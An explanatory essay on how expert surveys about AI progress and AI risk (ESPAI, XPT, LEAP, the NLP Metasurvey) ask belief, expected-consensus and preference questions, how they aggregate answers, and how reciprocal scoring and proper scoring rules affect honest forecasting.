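# Belief, expected consensus and preference questions in expert surveys about AI risk

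## Three questions a survey can put to an expert

Researchers survey AI experts about when AI systems might match or surpass human abilities and how dangerous such systems could be. There are no past cases from which to calculate either answer, so governments, companies and journalists rely on expert judgment. Researchers can ask experts for their own estimates, for guesses at what their colleagues think, or for their views on what ought to happen.

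Ruth, a hypothetical machine-learning researcher, thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control before 2100. She guesses that the median answer among her colleagues would be 5%. She also wants AI progress to be slower than it is.

Nobody could work out any of these answers from the other two. Ruth's 20% reflects how she reads the evidence. A researcher who reads it the same way but works among very worried people might guess that the median colleague says 30%. Someone who shares Ruth's guess of 5% for the median colleague might personally estimate 1%, because they find the profession too anxious, or 50%. The gap between Ruth's two numbers may come from an experiment she has seen and her colleagues have not, an argument she gives more weight, or a wrong picture of her colleagues, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

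Her wish for slower progress also depends on what she thinks a slowdown would do to the risk and how much she minds waiting for the benefits. A colleague could share both her numbers and still want faster progress, for fear that a pause would let less careful developers catch up. Another could put the risk at 1% and want a slowdown to protect people's jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about policy. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may reach different conclusions because they weigh security against innovation differently. The three answers may well correlate across a large group, but that would not show what any one person thinks.

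A *belief question* asks for the respondent's own probability or date for an event. An *expected-consensus question*, which forecasters also call a metaprediction, asks what other respondents believe or will say. A *preference question* asks what the respondent wants to happen or thinks people should do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a preference question from a survey by Field: "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities roughly as broad as a human's. The options ranged from never, through "eventually, but not soon" and "soon, but not as fast as possible", to building more powerful systems as fast as possible. The answers don't show when respondents expect AGI to arrive. Election pollsters make a similar distinction between asking "whom will you vote for?" and "who do you think will win?"

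### Four surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers from six venues took part. They were 15% of the people contacted, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The FAQ lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey.

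Most ESPAI questions are belief questions, such as when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents a few questions about other people's views, including how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. This is close to an expected-consensus question but gives less information, because a respondent who answers "a moderate amount" hasn't said whether they think the typical researcher expects HLMI earlier or later than they do. ESPAI also has preference questions, such as whether research on reducing AI risks should have higher priority. A question on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity is partly a belief question and partly a preference question, because respondents must predict the consequences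 and judge their worth.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people selected for excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They gave their own probabilities for disasters up to 2100, argued over them in teams, and predicted what the other participants would forecast, so XPT combined belief and expected-consensus questions.

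Since June 2025 the same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends one group of people a new survey roughly every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most LEAP questions ask for beliefs about a specific date, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute) describes a later survey in which the institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then from AI directly.

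Some LEAP questions, however, are expected-consensus questions, which are easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the first version of their paper reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist would write 23 whether nearly certain that 23% of colleagues would pick "rapid" or only just inclined to think so. The number is an expected share of votes and doesn't show how likely the panelist thinks rapid progress is. The institute later corrected the wording.

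The NLP Community Metasurvey ran from May to June 2022 among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the answers of the 327 of the 480 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of everyone who met that standard. Respondents first rated their agreement with each statement on a four-point scale with no neutral option. They then predicted what percentage of the target group would agree, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%.

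Some statements in the Metasurvey concern facts or the future, such as whether it is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Others are preferences, such as that NLP researchers should draw more on neighboring sciences. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict the consensus on every statement, so they could compare expected and actual consensus for both kinds. They could not collect probabilities this way, because someone who agrees that a catastrophe is "plausible" may have either 2% or 60% in mind.

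### A new question or new words

Survey authors should expect different answers when they switch from one kind of question to another. Ruth's 20% and 5% are both sincere, and each could be the correct answer to its question. If she gave 20% and 5% to two phrasings of the *same* belief question, at least one number would misreport her view, or she would have no settled view to report. A *wording effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is phrased.

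In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the probability of a milestone by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half for the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both versions are belief questions about the same event, and a person with firm and consistent beliefs would give answers that lie on the same probability curve in either version.

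Other variations change the event being asked about as well as the wording. ESPAI randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of its question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. According to AI Impacts, one version concerns future AI advances in general, another only human inability to control advanced AI, and another only the next 100 years. All three are belief questions, but the last two describe narrower events than the first, so lower probabilities for them would be consistent with the general version. The wording itself would be the likely explanation for a difference only if respondents gave a narrower event a higher probability.

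Random assignment matters here because it makes the groups comparable. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The 22-point spread could be a wording effect on a preference question, but the pollsters may also have reached different people at different times, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

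Survey authors often call any such change a "framing effect", but psychologists often reserve that term for the effect of describing the same information positively or negatively. "Wording effect" covers both uses. In the standard example of the narrower use, from a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose between programs against a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most prefer a program that will certainly save 200 people to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same program is described as one under which 400 people will certainly die, most prefer the gamble. Grace and colleagues cite that paper but use "framing" for the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities, and for the choice between asking about tasks and asking about occupations. Neither choice involves describing something positively or negatively.

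### Medians and means

Survey authors have to summarize hundreds of answers. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the most worried expert moves from 62% to 92%, the mean rises to 22% and the median stays at 5%.

Real answers about extinction have this lopsided shape. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the general version of the 2023 ESPAI question. The mean is higher than the middle researcher's answer because the most worried respondents pull it up. A newspaper could accurately print either number, so an expected-consensus question has to specify which one respondents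 should estimate. Ruth's guess of 5% would be exactly right about the median in that survey and more than 11 percentage points off about the mean.

Surveys calculate their headline figures in different ways. For its dates, ESPAI fits a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averages the curves. The group's forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. Murphy and colleagues generally report medians, but use means for the LEAP scenario question, where each panelist's three percentages add up to 100 but the three medians may not.

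### Rewarding a forecast

A *scoring rule* is a formula that scores a forecast by comparing it with what happened. A common one, from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier, uses squared error. The forecast is a number between 0 and 1, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the square of the difference between them. Lower scores are better. If Ruth gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, her score is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it does not happen, her score is 0.2² = 0.04.

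The rule also gives her a reason to be honest. Suppose she believes 20% but is tempted to report 5% to match her colleagues. Given her belief, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 5% gives 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825, which is worse. In general, if she believes *p* and reports *r*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is lowest when *r* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*.

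Most AI surveys offer no such reward. ESPAI paid its respondents about $50 in 2023 whatever they answered, and the organizers of the Metasurvey gave $10 to charity for each participant. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which such incentives made forecasts more accurate. They also worry that without these incentives people may use a belief question to express a preference. For example, researchers could raise or lower their risk estimates depending on whether they want or fear regulation.

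Scoring does not work for the events that matter most in debates about AI risk. A forecast made in 2023 that an event will not happen in the next 100 years cannot be confirmed until 2123, too late to reward anyone who made it. The general version of the ESPAI extinction question has no deadline, so the answer "it will not happen" can never be confirmed. If the event does happen, there may be nobody left to give or receive a reward.

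Closer deadlines help less when the event is rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. If none occurs by then, a forecast of 0.3% gets a squared error of 0.000009, and a forecast of 3% gets 0.0009. On a scale from 0 to 1, that difference barely rewards the lower forecast, and a single period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about which forecaster was better.

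One partial remedy is to score the same people on nearer, more ordinary events. LEAP includes questions with deadlines from the end of 2025 onward, partly so that Murphy and colleagues can examine how short-term accuracy relates to long-range beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise published an assessment of XPT participants' near-term accuracy in September 2025. This approach assumes that skill on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, which nobody can yet check for forecasts about the end of the century.

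Preference questions never have an outcome to score. Expected-consensus questions often have one as soon as the survey closes, because the organizers can compare each prediction with what the other respondents said. *Reciprocal scoring* uses this comparison to reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Under such a rule, Ruth would earn her reward for predicting 5% if that is what her colleagues say, whether or not her own estimate of 20% is closer to the truth.

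## The case for asking experts what they themselves believe

The answer to a belief question is about the event itself. When Ruth puts the risk at 20%, a minister can compare her number with other people's, or use it to decide what a safety rule is worth. Her guess that the median colleague would say 5% is about her colleagues, so before using it the same way, the minister would have to find out how well she knows them and how well they know AI.

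An expert's own estimate also reflects evidence that her colleagues may not have. Suppose 100 researchers have read the same papers and would put a risk at 5% on that basis, but ten of them have also seen unpublished results that raise their estimates to 20%. If the organizers ask for beliefs, the mean answer is (90 × 5 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 6.5%. If they ask for the median colleague's answer, all 100 could correctly write 5%, and the unpublished results would not affect the data. The belief answers do reflect those results, but their median is still 5%, so organizers would need to report more than the median to show the difference.

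Averaging also reduces error, because when one researcher overrates a new result and another underrates it, their errors partly cancel. If *n* forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging 100 forecasts reduces the typical error to a tenth of that of a single forecast. With ρ = 0.3, the typical error falls only to 55%, and going from 100 people to the 2,778 in the 2023 ESPAI hardly lowers it further.

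AI researchers read the same papers, so their errors are bound to be correlated to some degree. ESPAI respondents do at least answer separately and cannot copy one another. Discussion can move a group either way. In XPT, where participants argued in teams, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament while that of the domain experts grew by 35%, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

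Grace and colleagues defend ESPAI on two grounds. The first is that researchers know the technology and have watched it progress, so they are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. The second is that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor. Grace and colleagues do not call the result a reliable guide to the truth, and they recommend combining it with trend extrapolation, economic models and the views of professional forecasters.

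AI Impacts adds that a government that rushes a technology, or regulates it carefully, is already acting on a guess about how the technology will turn out. It argues that the stated guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often a better basis for policy than the unstated guess of whoever has to make the decision. The survey also corrected a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. Sincere answers were enough to do this, even if they were inaccurate as forecasts.

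Organizers who repeat a belief question can also see how experts react to news. Between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, the group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023, after a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, it had moved to 2047. Grace and colleagues added four publication venues for the 2023 round, but respondents from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

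### From one person's answers to a group forecast

Suppose Ruth gets the version of the HLMI question with fixed probabilities, and answers 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives these as the median answers among people who received this version in 2023. On a graph with years along the bottom and probability up the side, her answers are three points: 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2073.

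Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to the three points. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, which rises from zero toward 100% and never falls. Its density at time *t* is *t*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*t*/θ) / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*), where Γ is the gamma function, *k* sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. They choose the *k* and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's three probabilities and the curve. For Ruth, *k* is about 1.6 and θ about 15.5 years, and the curve passes within about half a percentage point of each of her answers. The curve also gives probabilities for years she wasn't asked about, such as 24% by 2033 and 70% by 2053.

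Grace and colleagues fit curves in the same way to the answers of respondents who were given fixed years. They need the curves to combine the two halves, because one half answered with years and the other with probabilities.

The last step is to average the curves, one year at a time. If Ruth's curve is at 50% in 2043 and two colleagues' curves are at 5% and 80%, the group curve is at 45%. In 2023 Grace and colleagues did this for 1,714 respondents, and the group curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The journal version of their paper is from October 2025, but its latest survey round is still the one from 2023.

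Averaging the years instead would have produced a meaningless figure, because some respondents write "never", which Grace and colleagues replace with 100 million years. Adamczewski calculates that the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. In a survey of 100 people, a single "never" would add about a million years to the mean, but it could lower an average of probabilities by at most one percentage point.

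Fitting gamma curves to people's answers distorts some of their views, because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and usually cannot pass through three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data, but when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the group forecast hardly changed.

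Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean made a larger difference. The median curve starts lower and later rises above the mean curve, so it implies a more confident forecast. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

Any single group curve hides disagreement. On full automation of labor, Adamczewski found that the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, so an average between them describes few respondents. When he pooled the HLMI and full-automation questions, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. The narrow band that Grace and colleagues print around their group curve shows only the statistical uncertainty about the average, which is small because so many people took part, but it is easy to misread as the range of opinion.

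### Who answers, and how carefully

Grace and colleagues accept that people who build AI systems may have no skill at predicting them, and note that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. They add that ESPAI answers differ so widely that few can be close to the truth.

XPT compares experts with people chosen for their forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Superforecasters and experts in their own fields had almost identical accuracy, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, as the argument for averaging implies.

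Individual forecasters were still less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Human extinction has no past trend to extend, so this result is a weaker argument against asking experts about catastrophe than against asking them about the price of hydrogen.

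A more common complaint about ESPAI is that about 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part. Grace and colleagues found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses. They cite a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. AI Impacts also points to a similar recent survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate. ESPAI's 15% is respectable by comparison, but its results could still be biased.

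Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another, and they extended the offer to everyone after the paid group responded at a much higher rate. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions on extinction.

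AI Impacts also checked whether people already worried about AI had pushed up the results. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond than average. Those who did respond expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risks, so their lower response rate probably reduced the survey's overall risk estimates.

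This is good evidence that a worried minority did not create the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the researchers who never opened the survey. Someone who thinks such forecasts are worthless might have ignored the invitation, and might also have put the risk at zero. In 2024 the organizers gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had refused, and only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

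ESPAI pays respondents a flat fee, which does not reward careful answers. But nobody pays them to agree with their peers either, and Grace and colleagues promise to keep the results anonymous, which removes one reason for respondents to adjust their answers to protect their reputations. Later events can partly settle whether unrewarded answers contain useful information.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

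The earliest check was encouraging. Levermore (2023) took the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry, and judged which ones AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. The experts' median answers implied that about nine would be achieved by then, and Levermore counted ten. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first. They would also have scored worse if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long, or one and a half times as long.

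Several of the 32 judgments were debatable, and Levermore estimated that the true count could be anywhere from 7 to 15. Still, people with no financial stake in their accuracy had been roughly right about the overall pace of AI progress over more than six years. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

Forecasts made in 2022 look much worse. XPT included questions on three language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test problems): MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY for understanding long texts. It also included a question on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

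| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about the subject. Expertise did not guarantee better forecasts in other fields, though. The Forecasting Research Institute found that domain experts overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did.

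People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people whom the AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than ESPAI respondents did. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Their forecasts were nearly exact on a machine-learning engineering test, too high on a software repair test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

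These forecasters were less accurate about what would happen outside the benchmarks. Although they were unusually confident about rapid progress, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

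Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, who had forecast faster progress than most. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

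Averaging cannot remove errors of this sort. In the formula above, errors that all point the same way mean a high ρ, so another thousand respondents with the same blind spot would barely change the average. Moving every expert's date earlier to correct for the bias would also be rash. Anyone who always predicts faster progress will seem like a good forecaster in a period of fast progress, and in Levermore's data from 2016 to 2023 this correction would have made the forecasts worse.

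### What a short record can show about 2100

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The organizers hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. But when the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' near-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, every correlation was close to zero. Epoch AI similarly found, over a single year, that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

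These results undercut the argument that the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves more trust because of their better record. In XPT their record was no better overall, and it was worse on AI. The results don't prove that short-run forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run forecasts, because thirty-eight questions on subjects from bioweapons to solar power measure ability only roughly, and a rough measure can miss a real connection.

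The experts' 3% is not necessarily the better estimate, because the risk of extinction depends on more than the speed of AI progress. A superforecaster might give a 20% chance that AI will far surpass human abilities by 2100, and a 2% chance of extinction if it does. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, the total is 0.4%. If recent progress persuaded this person to raise the 20% to 80%, the total would be 1.6%, still only about half of the experts' median. Benchmark scores and Olympiad medals are evidence about the first number. The second depends on whether people can control such systems and how governments and companies respond, which a forecaster can badly misjudge even after predicting every benchmark correctly.

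More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been less wrong than the superforecasters about the pace of AI, but the probability that AI causes extinction will still be a matter of judgment.

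## The case for asking experts what other experts will say

The main attraction of expected-consensus questions is that survey organizers can soon pay an expert for correctly predicting her colleagues' answers, whereas they would have to wait decades to pay her for being right about 2100. This attraction depends on her expecting her colleagues to study the evidence before they answer. She then has a reason to study it too, because the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to work out the answer herself.

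### How reciprocal scoring works

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a procedure. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that cannot communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organizer doesn't need to know what happens to score the predictions, so the method also works for questions that can never be resolved, such as how many lives a government would have saved with a policy it never adopted. Karger and colleagues also recommend it for long-run forecasts, including those about existential risks.

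In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. Players in such a contest soon stop asking which faces are prettiest. Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers creates a similar problem, because any number would earn the prize as long as everyone expected it. Karger and colleagues therefore have to explain why their forecasters would end up near the truth.

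In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If all three write 0, none of them gains by switching alone, because the answers would no longer match. The same holds at 100 million and at 500 million, so agreeing on 0 without thinking can be as stable as agreeing on 500 million after serious modeling.

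Suppose that Anna always does the serious modeling, and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. They can win only by matching her, so they have to do the modeling too. But this works only if everyone also believes that serious modeling leads to the same figure, and forecasters of AI risk have little reason to believe that. In XPT, the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk did not converge after months of argument.

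Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster submits a number *f*. The truth is θ, and the average of everyone else's forecasts is *f̄*. She spends effort *e*, which costs her *C*(*e*), and her overall satisfaction is

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*),

where α measures how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best forecast is a weighted average of her two guesses:

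*f* = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of *f̄*) / (α + π).

In the model, each person's effort produces a noisy reading of the truth that is as likely to be too high as too low. Ruth's best estimate of the truth is her own reading. Her colleagues' readings also center on the truth, so her best estimate of their average is the same number. Both halves of the formula therefore lead to the same answer, and she reports what she believes. With a bigger prize, she still answers honestly but has more reason to work hard, because effort makes her reading more precise.

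### When everyone expects the same bias

The formula gives a different result when Ruth thinks her colleagues are biased. Her own estimate is 20% and she expects theirs to be 5%. If the prize matters to her four times as much as the truth, she reports (1 × 20 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 8%. If only the prize matters, she reports 5%.

Everyone might reason this way at once. Suppose 100 researchers all privately put a risk at 20%, and each thinks the other 99 are complacent and will say 5%. They all write 5% and win the prize, and the organizers publish a number that none of the researchers believes. The organizers couldn't detect the problem from the scores, because every prediction was correct. Surveys can measure how well AI researchers know one another's views.

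Karger and colleagues reply that organizers should recruit people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. They point to superforecasters, who were well calibrated on subjects such as elections and economic output. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) This remedy is weaker for AI because the XPT superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, and anyone who knows that record has reason to expect low numbers from them again.

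A forecaster who cares about the prize may also withhold private information that she thinks the other team lacks. Lazy forecasters might settle for an obvious round number, and friends on opposite teams might agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging laziness by making everyone contribute to a visible team discussion and having outside judges rate the written reasoning. To make collusion harder, they suggest keeping team membership secret or scoring people against randomly chosen members of several other teams.

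### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate. They recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 1,284 after excluding people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants answered ten questions about June 30, a few weeks ahead, such as the price of oil, the number of new COVID-19 cases in India and the highest temperature in Sydney. For each quantity, they gave a central estimate and four other percentiles, which show how uncertain they were.

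The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to what happened. In the reciprocal-scoring group, they went to the people who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions and competed for prizes based on actual outcomes. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random.

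Karger and colleagues put all errors on a common scale so they could combine errors measured in different units, such as cases of disease and degrees of temperature. Zero is the control group's average error, and each unit is one standard deviation of that group's errors. Lower numbers are better. The median participant in every group is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise the control group's average.

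| Group | People | Median error, central estimates | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored on outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring improved central estimates nearly as much as ordinary scoring did. The difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.40), although with standard errors of 0.05 the experiment could have missed a gap of about 0.1. Across all five percentiles, reciprocal scoring produced only about two-thirds of the improvement that ordinary scoring did, a significant shortfall (*p* = 0.03). The two rewarded groups worked about equally hard, spending a median of 44 minutes under reciprocal scoring and 41 under ordinary scoring, compared with 37 in the control group.

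The method seems to have worked by getting most participants to write down their own best guess, as it should in theory. People in the reciprocal-scoring group were supposed to predict the superforecasters' answers, and they did it badly. Their median forecasts were about 122,000 new cases in India and 133 earthquakes worldwide, while the superforecasters' were about 75,000 and 180. But their forecasts were very close to those of the people predicting the events themselves, whose medians were about 118,000 cases and 130 earthquakes.

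The participants had no reason to do anything else, since few people have a theory about how superforecasters get Sydney's weather wrong. AI researchers, however, do have theories about one another's errors. The experiment was also tied to real outcomes in a way that a survey about 2100 would not be, because the panel whose forecasts the participants had to predict was competing for prizes based on those outcomes.

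### A test on questions without answers

Karger and colleagues then tried the method on a real policy problem. In the summer of 2020 they recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Each person forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted one of 13 measures, two of which combined several policies. The difference between the two forecasts was the estimated effect of the measure. The forecasters discussed the questions within their own teams for two weeks, and their bonuses depended on how close their forecasts came to the other team's median.

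The teams ranked the measures in a very similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020, where 1 is perfect agreement. As a group, they favored a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

Nobody can check these effects directly, so Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research, some of which agreed with the forecasters that bans on large gatherings did little. But the forecasters rated the stay-at-home order as the best single measure, while several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. The orders that states adopted were mostly looser than the one in the question, which may explain part of the disagreement.

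The forecasts of total deaths can be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the United States recorded nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and actual deaths had passed 316,000 by the end of September. Two teams of excellent forecasters, working separately, made the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for it. Their agreement about the policies is therefore weak evidence that they were right. The study also had no comparison group, and both teams could read the same epidemiological models, so they might have agreed just as closely without the incentive.

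In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and their estimates of the difference averaged 15%. The forecasters were chosen for their track records and worked among others like them, which is close to the best case for the method.

### LEAP's question about rapid progress

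Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with what other people say now. LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, instead asked panelists to predict how the panel would vote in December 2030 on whether progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. By then, the panel would have seen five more years of evidence.

In Murphy and colleagues' slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it writes respectable short stories. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days and write novels that need only normal editing. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform it, it writes prize-worthy novels, and it does years of research in months or even days. Panelists had to consider what AI could do at a reasonable cost, whether or not people were using it.

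Experts predicted on average that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". Superforecasters predicted 14% for "rapid", and the public predicted 26%. When Murphy and colleagues published the results on November 10, 2025, they wrote in three places that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. In one of those places, they contrasted the panel with the heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

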